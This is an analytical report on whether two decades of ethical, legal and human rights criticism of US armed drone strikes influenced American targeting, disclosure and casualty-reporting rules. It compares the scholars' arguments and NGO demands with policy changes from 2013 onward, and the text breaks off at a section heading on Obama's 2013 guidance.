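# Did Two Decades of Armed Drone Ethics Scholarship Change How Drones Were Used?

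## Armed drones, targeted killing and how influence can be recognised

An armed drone is a remotely piloted aircraft that carries weapons. Since the early 2000s the United States has used armed drones for targeted killing, the planned killing by a state of a chosen person who is not in its custody. It has done so in Afghanistan and Iraq, where American forces were openly at war, and in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, outside any declared theatre of war. Over the same period philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and human rights groups built up a large critical literature on the practice. The American rules for drone strikes changed several times, sometimes in the direction the critics wanted and sometimes away from it. Judging whether this literature helped cause any of the changes takes some knowledge of how a strike comes about, which law governs it and what would count as evidence of influence.

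### The aircraft and who flies it

Two models recur in the literature, the Predator and the Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists striking targets as the Reaper's first task and collecting intelligence as its second. The Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* page describes the aircraft as one part of a system that also includes a ground control station, a satellite link and crews for round-the-clock missions. A pilot and a sensor operator control it from the ground, often from another continent. They can watch a person for hours before anyone decides to fire, and they face no physical risk. Supporters stress that watching for so long lets a crew wait until civilians have moved away. Critics worry more that a government may find it too easy to kill when it puts none of its soldiers in danger.

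Two parts of the US government have flown these missions: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the armed forces, often through Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs secret raids and manhunts. Lawyers call the authority for intelligence work "Title 50" and the authority for the military "Title 10", after the relevant parts of the US Code, as *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) explains. Oversight is also split between the intelligence and defence committees of Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) notes occasional confusion over which have jurisdiction. The CIA and JSOC ran parallel campaigns in Yemen from 2011. According to The Intercept, which obtained a leaked Pentagon study of the military's campaign, the CIA reportedly kept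 its own kill list and rules. President Barack Obama came to prefer that the CIA locate suspects and the military fire on them. In 2017 the International Business Times relayed reports that President Donald Trump had loosened this arrangement. Most of the detailed evidence on how officials approve strikes comes from the military side.

### A short chronology

In 2002 President George W. Bush authorised the use of a Predator drone to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, *Double Standards*, 2021). The CIA's campaign in Pakistan began on 17 June 2004 with the missile that killed the Taliban commander Nek Mohammed; Zenko (2014) and Airwars' *The Bush Years* both give that date. Strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010 and then declined, according to figures in The Express Tribune's *At least 1,623 militants killed in US drone strikes*. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages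 a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) dates the last documented American strike there to mid-2018.

On 22 May 2013 Obama issued written rules for strikes, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), better known as the Presidential Policy Guidance or PPG. It tightened the conditions for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's label for places it treats as war zones. In July 2016 Executive Order 13732 added commitments on preventing, investigating and reporting civilian casualties, and that August, with a lawsuit pending, the administration released a redacted text of the PPG. Trump replaced the PPG with looser rules, set out in a White House (2017) document. President Joe Biden tightened the rules again in October 2022, and the White House informed Congress the next month in its *Notification of a Change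 to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022). The Associated Press described this as a return to the rules in place at the end of the Obama administration. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that in early 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive loosening the rules again.

Two Democratic presidents tightened the rules for drone strikes, and one Republican president loosened them twice. Anyone who claims that scholarship changed the rules has to consider the simpler possibility that the changes resulted from elections.

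### War rules and peacetime rules

The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict, lets a party to a war kill enemy fighters because of their status, whether or not they threaten anyone at that moment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Issues Related to the Lethal Targeting of U.S. Citizens* calls it "seemingly more permissive" than the alternatives for this reason. Human rights law, which governs policing and most of what a state does outside war, starts from the right to life and lets officials kill deliberately only as a last resort against an imminent threat to someone's life. A militant commander asleep at home is therefore a lawful target under the law of war, but under human rights law the state has to try to arrest him.

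Even in war the permission has limits. The Department of Defense's *Report on Process for Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations* (2014), written for Congress, defines the two that matter most for drones. Distinction means that forces may intentionally aim only at lawful targets, such as combatants and other military objectives. Proportionality means that the collateral damage they anticipate must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they expect. A commander may therefore order an attack that is expected to kill civilians if the expected military advantage is large enough. The PPG was stricter. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no "non-combatants" would be killed or injured, though it excluded from that term anyone the United States could already lawfully target. This extra protection was policy, so the next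 president could replace it without asking Congress.

Lawyers disagree about which body of law applies in a place like Yemen. The US Department of Defense holds that the United States is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, that the authorisation Congress passed in 2001 does not confine this conflict to any particular territory, and that national self-defence is a further legal ground for using force. Pearlstein (2013), in *Enhancing Due Process in Targeted Killing*, found broad agreement that targeted killing can be lawful in some circumstances, in armed conflict or national self-defence, but "a world of dispute" over how to conduct it lawfully. Aftergood (2012), summarising a congressional research memorandum, adds that strikes also raise the question of the sovereignty of the country where they occur. The ACLU takes a harder line in *Trump’s Secret Rules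 for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*, arguing that the government invoked the rules of war to permit what are really extrajudicial executions.

It is also unsettled how far a state's human rights duties extend abroad. The main treaty on civil and political rights refers to people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. *US Counterterrorism and the Human Rights of Foreigners Abroad* describes how courts have read such clauses more widely over time. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights held that Iranians killed by Turkish airstrikes inside Iran had been within Turkey's jurisdiction, though Turkey did not control the ground. The court has no authority over the United States, but critics could build on its reasoning.

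This explains why strikes outside recognised war zones drew the most criticism. Raman and colleagues point out that the United States carried them out largely on its own authority and that they raised questions of sovereignty which strikes in an authorised war did not. UN bodies, human rights groups and university researchers systematically tracked the strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen but said little about those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The boundary is less firm than it sounds, because "areas of active hostilities" is a policy concept with no fixed legal meaning, as Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* explains. The 2022 rules still counted Iraq as such an area after American forces there had moved to a non-combat role.

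### From intelligence to a strike

In a planned strike, analysts first make the case that a person matters to an armed group. An intelligence officer then confirms the person's location, estimates how losing that person would affect the group and presents the case to a commander. The drone crew's long observation also informs the judgement. In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the people are and targets them because their behaviour looks like that of militants. Raman and colleagues give the example of young men doing jumping jacks at an apparent training camp.

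Next comes the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a military briefing, reduces it to five questions, which the 2015 edition of the methodology from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) retains:

1. Can the attacker positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
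3. Would another weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Planners estimate casualties only at the last of five levels of analysis, using the area affected, the likely population density by day or night, and a casualty multiplier. The briefing acknowledges that the method does not account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors, changed tactics or unknown passers-by.

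It also depends on the first answer being right. *Guest Post*, McNeal's summary of his research on US targeting, reported that civilian casualties occurred in under 1 per cent of pre-planned operations in the military's Middle East command that followed the method. Failed identification accounted for 70 per cent of those cases and weapon malfunction for 22 per cent. A commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in only 8 per cent. These figures depend on the military's ability to notice that it has killed a civilian. But they show that the weak point is the intelligence, which comes before any weighing of civilian lives against military advantage.

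A lawyer reviews the proposal against the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may fire and who must approve. McNeal found that a pre-planned strike needed the defence secretary's approval if planners expected at least 30 civilian casualties in Iraq around 2005, or at least one in Afghanistan around 2010. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon dropped such cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018, so older accounts of approval no longer describe current practice.

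Strikes outside war zones needed approval from more senior officials. The study that The Intercept obtained describes the process for JSOC in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The file on a suspect, condensed into a "baseball card", went from the task force to the regional command, the Joint Chiefs, the defence secretary, the senior officials of the National Security Council and finally Obama. He approved the target but not each attempted strike. JSOC then had 60 days to strike, and the regional commander, the US ambassador, the CIA station chief and in principle the host government each had to agree. If the 60 days ran out, analysts had to rebuild the case, which a former special operations officer thought could create pressure to strike before the deadline.

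The PPG made this more formal. Under the Department of Defense's procedure, separate legal, policy and operational reviews informed each proposal, so whether a target was lawful was considered separately from whether striking him was wise. The defence secretary's approval was conditional on review by other departments, and the president decided if the heads of those departments disagreed. Defensive strikes, which protect American or partner forces in imminent danger, bypassed this process. CBS News notes that the regional command can usually authorise them without the White House.

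### What would count as influence

The literature influenced a policy if, without it, the policy would have been different or would have come later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the literature, and the order of events alone is weak evidence of influence. Critics published before the rules tightened in 2013, but strikes in Pakistan were already falling by then, and officials told Raman and colleagues that the stricter standard was in use well before Obama announced it.

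Heupel and colleagues, political scientists who studied why the United States adopted protections for foreigners abroad, look for evidence that someone objected to a violation, that policymakers responded to the objection, and that a safeguard followed. If a court demands a reform but officials feel no need to obey, the ruling cannot explain a reform that appears later. Heupel and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an objection can lead policymakers to respond.

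Coercion is change forced on a government by courts, sanctions or public shaming. Shamed by the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, Congress passed its first post-2001 law against torture by US personnel. A Supreme Court ruling forced Congress to act on detainees at Guantánamo. If a change was coerced, there should be evidence that the government faced immediate consequences, that officials felt they had to act, and that the new rule closely matches what was demanded, perhaps citing the judgment. The change should also come quickly, and the government should concede little.

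In strategic learning, officials conclude that a change serves the state's long-term interest. They may fear that allies will stop sharing intelligence, or want to set a standard for other countries to follow. The evidence for this is a debate about future advantages and disadvantages before anyone is forcing officials to act.

Moral persuasion requires that officials come to believe the change is right. It should be slow but produce the most far-reaching protections, because people who are convinced want safeguards that work. Officials should give moral reasons in private deliberations as well as in speeches, and the protections should last after the pressure has gone, at least while the same people hold office.

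These traces are easy to misread. An official who thinks it wrong to kill civilians may tell a meeting that it helps the enemy recruit, because that argument is more likely to persuade the others there. The record then looks like strategic learning. The scheme of Heupel and colleagues also covers only the last step, the effect on policymakers, and leaves out what persuaded the people who put pressure on them. If a philosopher convinces a human rights group and the group's campaign embarrasses the White House, the case counts as coercion, although an ethical argument started it. The literature may therefore have mattered through other people even where the finding is coercion or strategic learning.

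### Targeting, disclosure and casualty reporting

Critics wanted changes in several areas, and success in one is little evidence of success in the others. Targeting covers who may be killed, where, and how sure the attacker must be. Disclosure covers what the government publicly acknowledges, including the rules themselves. Biden's rules stayed secret until a partial release, which Kokotakis (2023) reported that summer. Casualty reporting means officially counting the dead and publishing the count.

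Events since 2025 show how far these can diverge. Hegseth's directive loosened targeting, yet the Pentagon still sent Congress its annual civilian casualty report on 10 August 2026. Human Rights Watch disputes that report in *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in 2025 left out everyone who died in American airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Sterman (2026) examined reports of new drone strikes that American officials denied in *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*

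Some kinds of evidence are more informative about these outcomes than others. Comparing policy texts with critics' demands can show whether a government adopted a demand and in what wording. Officials' testimony is the most direct evidence of motive, though people tend to judge their own past decisions favourably. Casualty data can show whether fewer civilians died after a rule changed, but not why the rule changed. Disclosure records date each release and the lawsuit or law that came before it. The military's own studies can show whether criticism reached the people who plan strikes. Opinion research tests whether ethical arguments change the public's views, which might in turn influence politicians. Comparison cases come closest to providing the missing counterfactual, since another country or another weapon may have met with similar criticism and a different result.

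## What scholars and human rights groups argued, and when

One of the first philosophical papers devoted to armed drones, "Moral Predators," defended them. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser published it in the *Journal of Military Ethics* at the end of 2010. Strawser had served eight years in the Air Force, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, and was on his way to a post at the Naval Postgraduate School. Most later scholars were more critical, but they disagreed about what was wrong. Some objected to killing without risk, some thought drones made force too easy to use, and others faulted the legal theory the United States used to choose its targets. Lawyers and human rights groups largely kept out of this dispute and pressed for information, legal limits and investigations. This difference matters for any claim of influence, because a government can publish a legal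 memorandum but can do little about the objection that its drone pilots kill without risk to themselves.

### The duty to spare the crew

Strawser starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. For example, an army that owns a bomb-disposal robot should not send a soldier to defuse the bomb by hand. Strawser argues that, by the same reasoning, if a military action is just and a drone can carry it out without a significant loss of capability, the military has a duty to use the drone instead of a crewed aircraft.

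Strawser's conclusion covers only just actions, so it gives no reason to fly a drone on an unjust mission. It also fails if drone crews are worse than pilots at telling fighters from civilians. Within those limits, Strawser sees nothing new in drones. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his description of them as a further step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". Anyone who accepts artillery and high-altitude bombing but objects to drones has to explain why drones are different.

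Critics can best answer Strawser by challenging his comparison of a drone with a crewed aircraft on the same mission. If a president would have sent nobody had a pilot's life been at stake, the alternative to the drone strike is no strike. The drone then spares no pilot any danger, and the principle gives no reason to fly it. Other critics start from proportionality. In a survey of Strawser's opponents, Hall counts the philosopher Jai Galliott among the more centrist. Galliott, following the just war theorist Michael Walzer, argues that drone warfare fails the test of proportionality, properly understood, and that governments should therefore regulate drones more heavily or use them less.

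### Killing without risk

One traditional explanation of why soldiers may kill people who have committed no crime is that soldiers on each side threaten those on the other, so each kills in something like self-defence. The legal theorist Paul Kahn argued in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002), before drones were a public issue, that this permission weakens when one side can kill without danger to itself. That side then needs the kind of reason a police officer needs, such as evidence that this particular person is about to kill someone.

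Christian Enemark, a scholar of military ethics, applied the argument to drones in *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013). He added that societies have honoured soldiers partly for their courage, and that it is unclear how much of that standing remains for a drone operator who kills from a base in Nevada and goes home after a shift. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou went further in *Théorie du drone* (2013; English translation 2015). He argued that a drone strike is closer to a manhunt than to combat, because the target can only hide or run. He also attacked philosophers such as Strawser for supplying a moral vocabulary that makes this kind of killing look humane.

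The usual reply is that individual soldiers have never had to be in danger themselves to be permitted to kill. A gunner may shell a barracks from thirty kilometres away, and the law of war allows attacks on sleeping troops. A militant who cannot reach the drone's crew may still be planning to kill somebody else, and defending other people is as good a reason to kill as defending oneself. Many contemporary philosophers, including Strawser, also reject mutual risk as the basis of the permission to kill. They argue that the permission depends on whether the target is responsible for an unjust threat, and that the attacker's own risk does not change whether the killing is right.

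The Brooklyn Rail (2016) tests these intuitions by varying the justice of the cause. Killing people who cannot strike back does resemble extermination, but this troubles us less if the strike really prevents ethnic cleansing or a major terrorist attack. The duty to protect one's own soldiers likewise seems less compelling if they are serving an unjust cause. This suggests that the imbalance of risk matters less morally than Enemark and Chamayou think.

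The objection is stronger outside war zones. In Afghanistan, a drone crew could claim to be protecting American infantry a few kilometres from the target. In rural Yemen there were usually no such troops, so the attacker had to show that the target threatened someone elsewhere. Human rights law requires much the same thing, so the philosophers' objection overlaps here with the lawyers' demands.

### Whether drones make force too easy

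In "The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition" (2011), Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun accepted that drones might help a military spare civilians, but they worried more about the decision to use force at all. The just war tradition, the long Western debate over when war is permissible, treats force as a last resort. Leaders who would once have tried arrest or diplomacy rather than risk losing a pilot in an air raid may skip those steps when drones remove that risk. Brunstetter and Braun suggested that small, repeated strikes may need their own moral rules, stricter than those for full-scale war.

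The political scientist Sarah Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag called the problem a moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking more risks when they are protected from the consequences. They made the argument in the *New York Times* in July 2012 and developed it in their book *Drone Warfare* (2014).

Within six months of the newspaper article, the idea had appeared in a report for policymakers, Micah Zenko's *Reforming U.S. Drone Strike Policies* (2013). Zenko, who worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank with close ties to government, cited Kreps and Kaag for the claim that drone strikes create a moral hazard. He thanked Kreps as a member of the report's advisory committee, which also included General Stanley McChrystal. Zenko judged that decision-makers were "now much more likely to use lethal force" than in the past. President Bush had authorised 50 targeted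 killings outside battlefields and President Obama 350, and more than 95 per cent of such killings since 2001 were drone strikes.

Those numbers are consistent with the argument but don't prove it, because nobody knows how many raids or bombing runs Obama would have ordered without drones. During the same years, the CIA reportedly built up a force of about three thousand Pashtuns on the Afghan border to gather intelligence and to capture or kill suspects, and the Pakistani army cleared the airspace for American drones. Either change could have increased the number of strikes, even with other aircraft.

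Strawser answered the moral hazard argument by saying that a commander with a justified mission today may not endanger a crew to discourage other leaders from unjustified missions later. One can also argue that a lower threshold for using force is bad only if the extra uses of force are wrong. Zenko conceded that other weapons would almost certainly have killed more bystanders per targeted killing. Defenders of drones often object that many public worries about drones are really worries about war, or about air power in general. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* makes this objection but still includes moral hazard in a short list of problems specific to remotely piloted aircraft.

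### The doctrine or the machine

The political scientist Michael Boyle criticised drone strikes as strategically harmful in the journal *International Affairs* in January 2013. In "The Legal and Ethical Implications of Drone Warfare" (2015), he argued that the main problem was the legal doctrine rather than the aircraft. Under that doctrine, the war with al-Qaeda had no borders, and officials read "imminent" broadly. A president who accepts the doctrine can kill the same people with cruise missiles or commandos.

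Zenko had similarly concluded that the disputed strikes on rescuers, funerals and unidentified men came from "policy choices about how targets are selected", not from any property of the drone. Human rights groups agreed that the weapon itself was lawful.

Zenko supplies most of a good reply. A Predator or Reaper could stay over a target for more than fourteen hours fully armed, compared with four hours or less for a fighter jet, and nobody could capture its pilot. Zenko concluded that drones were "not just another weapons platform" because they removed many of the political and diplomatic consequences of targeted killing. Without drones, presidents would not have attempted many of the killings that the doctrine authorised. Boyle seems right about what a reformer should try to change, but Kreps and Kaag better explain why presidents relied on the doctrine so often.

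### Alston's UN report

Lawyers had raised objections earlier. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, argued in "Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones" (2010) that the strikes in Pakistan were illegal because the United States was not fighting an armed conflict there. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to obtain the government's legal reasoning in March 2010 and wrote to President Obama in April to condemn the policy.

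The most prominent early document was *Report of the Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary or Arbitrary Executions* (Alston, 2010). Philip Alston, a New York University law professor, wrote it as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an unpaid independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. The 29-page report examines targeted killing by several states, including Israel and Russia. It is a legal analysis of public information and involved no fieldwork where the strikes took place. According to *Expert Critizes Targeted Killings, US Drone Attacks* (Raja, 2010), the two main problems Alston identified were that states claimed the right to kill in far too many circumstances and that they were accountable to nobody for how they used it.

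Alston was more moderate on legality than many campaigners. He thought targeted killing can be lawful in an armed conflict, even against a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Outside armed conflict, he thought killing with a drone was "almost never likely to be legal", because human rights law does not let officials make a person's death the sole aim of an operation. He asked governments to disclose the legal basis for their killings, the safeguards against error, and the procedures for investigating and prosecuting wrongful deaths, but accepted that they might have to protect intelligence sources.

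Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had given the government's answer in a speech that March. He argued that members of al-Qaeda and associated groups were belligerents and therefore lawful targets, that a state at war owes its targets no legal process, and that American procedures were "extremely robust". Alston called the speech evasive because Koh did not say how wide the conflict was or exactly who counted as a target. Some readers thought Alston had overstated his own case. Heath, in *Thoughts on the Targeted Killings Report*, called the "almost never" claim too conclusory and thought even human rights law could allow such strikes in limited cases, if the target was dangerous enough. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for disclosure, because without the facts about a strike, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was one of the rare exceptions.

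After leaving the UN post, Alston returned to the subject in *The CIA and Targeted Killings Beyond Borders* (2011), which dealt with the CIA's accountability under American and international law.

### Testimony from Pakistan

Until 2012 most of this legal work relied on press reports and official speeches. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and NYU, added testimony from more than 130 people interviewed over nine months. They included 69 who had witnessed strikes or surveillance in North Waziristan, survived a strike or lost a relative in one. The researchers could not enter the region, so witnesses travelled to them, sometimes for days and through dozens of checkpoints.

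The clinics found significant evidence that drones had killed civilians, though American officials at the time put the number of civilian deaths at zero or in single digits. In one of their cases, a March 2011 strike on a meeting of tribal elders killed some 40 people. They also described harm not included in casualty counts. Drones circled day and night, and people told the researchers that they avoided gatherings and funerals, kept children out of school, and hesitated to help the wounded because a second missile might follow the first. The clinics doubted that the strikes made Americans safer and cited an estimate that only 2 per cent of the dead were high-level targets.

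Reprieve, a British charity, proposed the clinics' research. Its Pakistani partner, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, arranged most of the interviews with the 69 victims and witnesses, nine of whom were its clients. The two organisations paid for most of the witnesses' travel, but nobody paid for testimony, and the clinics report that they designed the study and wrote it up independently. The clinics learned about women's lives mostly from male relatives and health workers. The testimony is good evidence that particular strikes killed particular civilians, especially where medical records, photographs or missile fragments support it, but it cannot show how common the fear or the missed schooling was, because the lawyers who found the witnesses were looking for people whom drones had harmed.

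The clinics asked the government to release its legal memoranda, publish the criteria for signature strikes, allow independent investigations, compensate civilians and stop striking the same place again as rescuers arrived. The research team also planned an advocacy campaign to follow publication, according to Stanford Law School's *Living Under Drones* page.

### Zenko's proposals

Zenko's January 2013 report addressed officials in terms of American interests. It drew on more than sixty interviews with current and former officials and accepted that drones were valuable against terrorists. Waxman (2013), in *Micah Zenko's CFR Report on Drones Policy*, noted with approval that Zenko implicitly rejected sweeping claims against drone strikes and asked how the government should use the strikes.

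Zenko found a gap between whom officials said they were targeting and whom the drones had killed. Officials spoke of senior al-Qaeda leaders and plotters against the United States. Most of the estimated three thousand dead were low-level, unidentified militants, who were mainly fighting their own governments. Zenko wanted the president to close the gap by:

- limiting targeted killing to leaders of al-Qaeda and its affiliates and to people with a direct role in plots against the United States or its allies;
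- ending signature strikes, or explaining publicly how they satisfied distinction and proportionality;
- reviewing the division of strikes between the CIA and the military;
- publishing the procedures for preventing, investigating and making amends for civilian harm.

Zenko also asked Congress to hold hearings and to withhold money if the administration refused to cooperate. In *Transferring CIA Drone Strikes to the Pentagon* (April 2013), Zenko proposed moving the CIA's strikes to the armed forces, arguing that the government cannot legally acknowledge covert action.

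Zenko argued for reform on prudential grounds. He argued that public pressure had forced the Bush administration to give up harsh interrogation and warrantless wiretapping, and could do the same to drones. Other countries would also soon have armed drones and would copy American practice. Zenko wrote that the choice was between reform "by design" and reform "by default". Heupel and colleagues' terms would make this an appeal to strategic learning, with the prospect of coercion as the incentive. If officials later adopted Zenko's proposals, that would not show that a moral argument had persuaded them.

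### The four demands of April 2013

On 11 April 2013 ten organisations sent Obama a letter, Human Rights Watch's *Shared Concerns Regarding U.S. Drone Strikes and Targeted Killings*. They included the ACLU, Amnesty International, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, and human rights centres at Columbia and New York University. They made four demands, each with detailed requests. This report measures later policy changes against those demands because so many groups agreed on them and stated them precisely.

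1. Disclose the standards and criteria. The groups wanted the legal memoranda of the Justice Department, the CIA and the Pentagon, the counterterrorism manual that the *Washington Post* had described in January, and the criteria for kill lists and signature strikes.
2. Comply with international law. The government should presume that unidentified people are civilians. Outside armed conflict it should kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, as a last resort. It should also say which groups counted as "associated forces", and why.
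3. Allow congressional oversight and judicial review. All members of Congress should see the legal opinions. The administration should stop using secrecy and similar doctrines to have lawsuits dismissed before a court reached their substance.
4. Investigate and respond to civilian harm. The groups asked for official counts of the dead and injured, the definitions of "civilian" and "militant" behind them, standards for investigations after a strike, and redress that victims could actually obtain.

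The groups did not call for an end to drone strikes or targeted killing. They were less blunt than Zenko about signature strikes, and mainly asked which "signatures" were sufficient and when. They also rejected a special court to approve targets in advance, a reform then popular in Washington, because they thought it would lend strikes "a veneer of judicial review" without restraining the president.

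Obama issued the Presidential Policy Guidance six weeks later, too soon for the letter to have inspired it, and the *Post*'s January story suggests that officials were already writing rules down. Most of the demands were older than the letter. Alston had asked for disclosure and investigations in 2010, and Amnesty and other groups had sent Obama a similar list of requests in May 2012. Inside the administration, John Brennan, Obama's nominee to run the CIA, supported part of the fourth demand. He had told the Senate in February that the United States should publicly acknowledge mistaken killings, and he went on to endorse publishing the total number of civilian deaths. The letter is best read as a record of what the main human rights groups wanted by the spring of 2013.

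### The reports of October 2013

Five months after Obama's speech announcing the new rules, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International presented two field investigations at a joint news conference.

Human Rights Watch's *Between a Drone and Al-Qaeda* (2013) covers six attacks in Yemen, one in 2009 and five in 2012 and 2013. Researchers spent six weeks in the country, interviewed more than 90 people, and examined videos and weapon remnants. For safety reasons they could not visit most of the sites, though Yemeni consultants reached two. The attacks killed 82 people, at least 57 of them civilians. Human Rights Watch judged that two attacks clearly violated the law of war and that the other four may have.

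The headline figure includes at least 41 civilians who died in a single attack in 2009, when the US Navy fired cruise missiles carrying cluster munitions at the hamlet of al-Majalah. Another 12 people died in a 2012 attack at Sarar, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether drones or warplanes carried it out. These were the two clear violations. Drones certainly carried out the other four attacks, which killed 15 people. The summaries identify four of the dead as civilians, including a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda and a policeman who had come to protect him. Six cases cannot show which weapon is safer in general, but the worst results in these six came, or may have come, from other weapons under the same targeting policy. That favours Boyle's view that the doctrine is the main problem.

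Human Rights Watch also checked the attacks against Obama's own rules. It thought the targets of at least two of the drone strikes could have been captured. A suspected al-Qaeda leader killed at Wessab in April 2013 had travelled openly to settle local disputes and met regularly with officials. All six attacks came before the speech, so they are not evidence that the administration broke the rules after announcing them. But the comparison was reasonable because the White House had claimed that the rules were already in force or being phased in.

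Amnesty International's *Will I Be Next?* (2013) examined nine of the 45 reported strikes in North Waziristan between January 2012 and August 2013. Amnesty staff carried out more than 60 interviews. They feared that local actors would give them false accounts, so they used several local teams that worked separately and then compared results. They also checked testimony against photographs, video and satellite images. In one case a missile killed Mamana Bibi, aged 68, as she gathered vegetables near her grandchildren. In another, missiles killed 18 labourers, some at their evening meal and others as they came to help the wounded.

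Amnesty was "seriously concerned" that these and other strikes had been unlawful and might amount to extrajudicial executions or war crimes. It could not be sure, because the American government would not say whom it had targeted or why. According to the Catholic magazine America, the government replied that it would "strongly disagree" with any finding that it had broken international law. It released no facts about the individual strikes that would have let anyone check.

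Two UN experts reported to the General Assembly the same autumn. Christof Heyns, in a United Nations report on armed drones and the right to life, warned against permissive readings of the law and stressed transparency. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces part of the other report, by Ben Emmerson, the expert on counter-terrorism. Emmerson held that a list of named targets is lawful in an armed conflict and, if the intelligence is reliable, is a model application of the principle of distinction. Outside armed conflict, his position was close to Alston's. He examined civilian casualties further in a United Nations (2014) report the following March.

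On 4 December nine of the ten groups wrote to Obama again. In Human Rights Watch's *Joint letter to President Obama on Drone Strikes and Targeted Killings* (2013), they welcomed his stated intention to restrict lethal force but complained that the government had disclosed nothing further since May. The full text of the new rules was still classified.

### How much appeared before practice changed

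Two dates divide the literature: July 2011, after which reported civilian deaths from strikes in Pakistan fell, and May 2013, when Obama announced new rules. The table lists the works on armed drones discussed here by when they first appeared. It leaves out Kahn's article, which was about riskless warfare before the drone campaigns.

| Date | Work | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | O'Connell on Pakistan | Legal argument |
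| May 2010 | Alston's UN study | Legal analysis |
| December 2010 | Strawser, "Moral Predators" | Ethics, in favour of drones |
| September 2011 | Alston on the CIA | Legal analysis |
| Autumn 2011 | Brunstetter and Braun | Ethics |
| July 2012 | Kreps and Kaag in the *New York Times* | Ethics |
| September 2012 | Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law | Field interviews and legal analysis |
| January 2013 | Zenko's reform proposals | Policy |
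| January 2013 | Boyle on strategic costs | Strategy |
| April 2013 | Chamayou (in English 2015) | Ethics |
| 11 April 2013 | Human Rights Watch and nine other groups | Joint demands |
| 16 April 2013 | Zenko on CIA strikes | Policy |
| 2013 | Enemark | Ethics |
| Autumn 2013 | Heyns, for the United Nations | Legal analysis |
| Autumn 2013 | Emmerson, in the ICRC casebook | Legal analysis |
| 22 October 2013 | Human Rights Watch on Yemen | Field investigation |
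| 22 October 2013 | Amnesty International on Pakistan | Field investigation |
| 4 December 2013 | Human Rights Watch and eight other groups | Follow-up demands |
| March 2014 | Emmerson, for the United Nations | Inquiry into civilian casualties |
| 2014 | Kaag and Kreps, *Drone Warfare* | Ethics |
| 2015 | Boyle on law and ethics | Legal and ethical argument |

Only three of the 21 works appeared before mid-2011. Two were legal criticisms, and the third, a work of ethics, argued for using drones. Nine came out between mid-2011 and Obama's speech in May 2013, including three in April 2013. Nine came later, counting Enemark's book, for which the table gives only a year. The proportions are rough because this is a selection of prominent works.

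Deaths in Pakistan began to fall before the Stanford and New York University interviews and the October 2013 investigations, so neither can have started the decline. The investigations also came too late to shape the Presidential Policy Guidance, though they could still affect how officials applied it and what they disclosed. Earlier influence is harder to rule out, because officials can hear an argument in a lawsuit or a private meeting before anyone publishes it. In March 2010, for example, the ACLU was already suing and Koh was answering critics.

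The works also differ in how easily an official could have acted on them. Alston, the two law clinics, Zenko and the ten groups asked for things a president could order, such as releasing a memorandum, narrowing a target list or counting the dead. Boyle's argument called for a change of doctrine, which was possible but much harder, since the doctrine was the government's legal ground for striking at all. Strawser asked for little that the Air Force was not already doing. Enemark and Chamayou objected to the crew's safety from harm, which left officials almost no room for compromise, because a stricter standard of certainty protects bystanders but leaves the crew just as safe.

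Rules can only partly address the moral hazard argument. They can't restore the political risk of losing a pilot, but a duty to attempt capture first, or to justify each strike to Congress, would put another burden on leaders who use force. Of the philosophical arguments, this one is the most likely to have influenced the rules.

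## Policy documents compared with the critics' demands

Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden issued four sets of written rules on lethal force and civilian casualties between 2013 and 2022, and Trump reinstated one of them in January 2025. Officials initially kept three of the four secret and later released them with passages blacked out. Enough of each text is public to compare it with the demands that ten human rights groups made in April 2013. The groups wanted the US government to publish its targeting standards, obey international law, let Congress and the courts review strikes, and investigate and make amends for civilian harm.

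### Obama's guidance of May 2013

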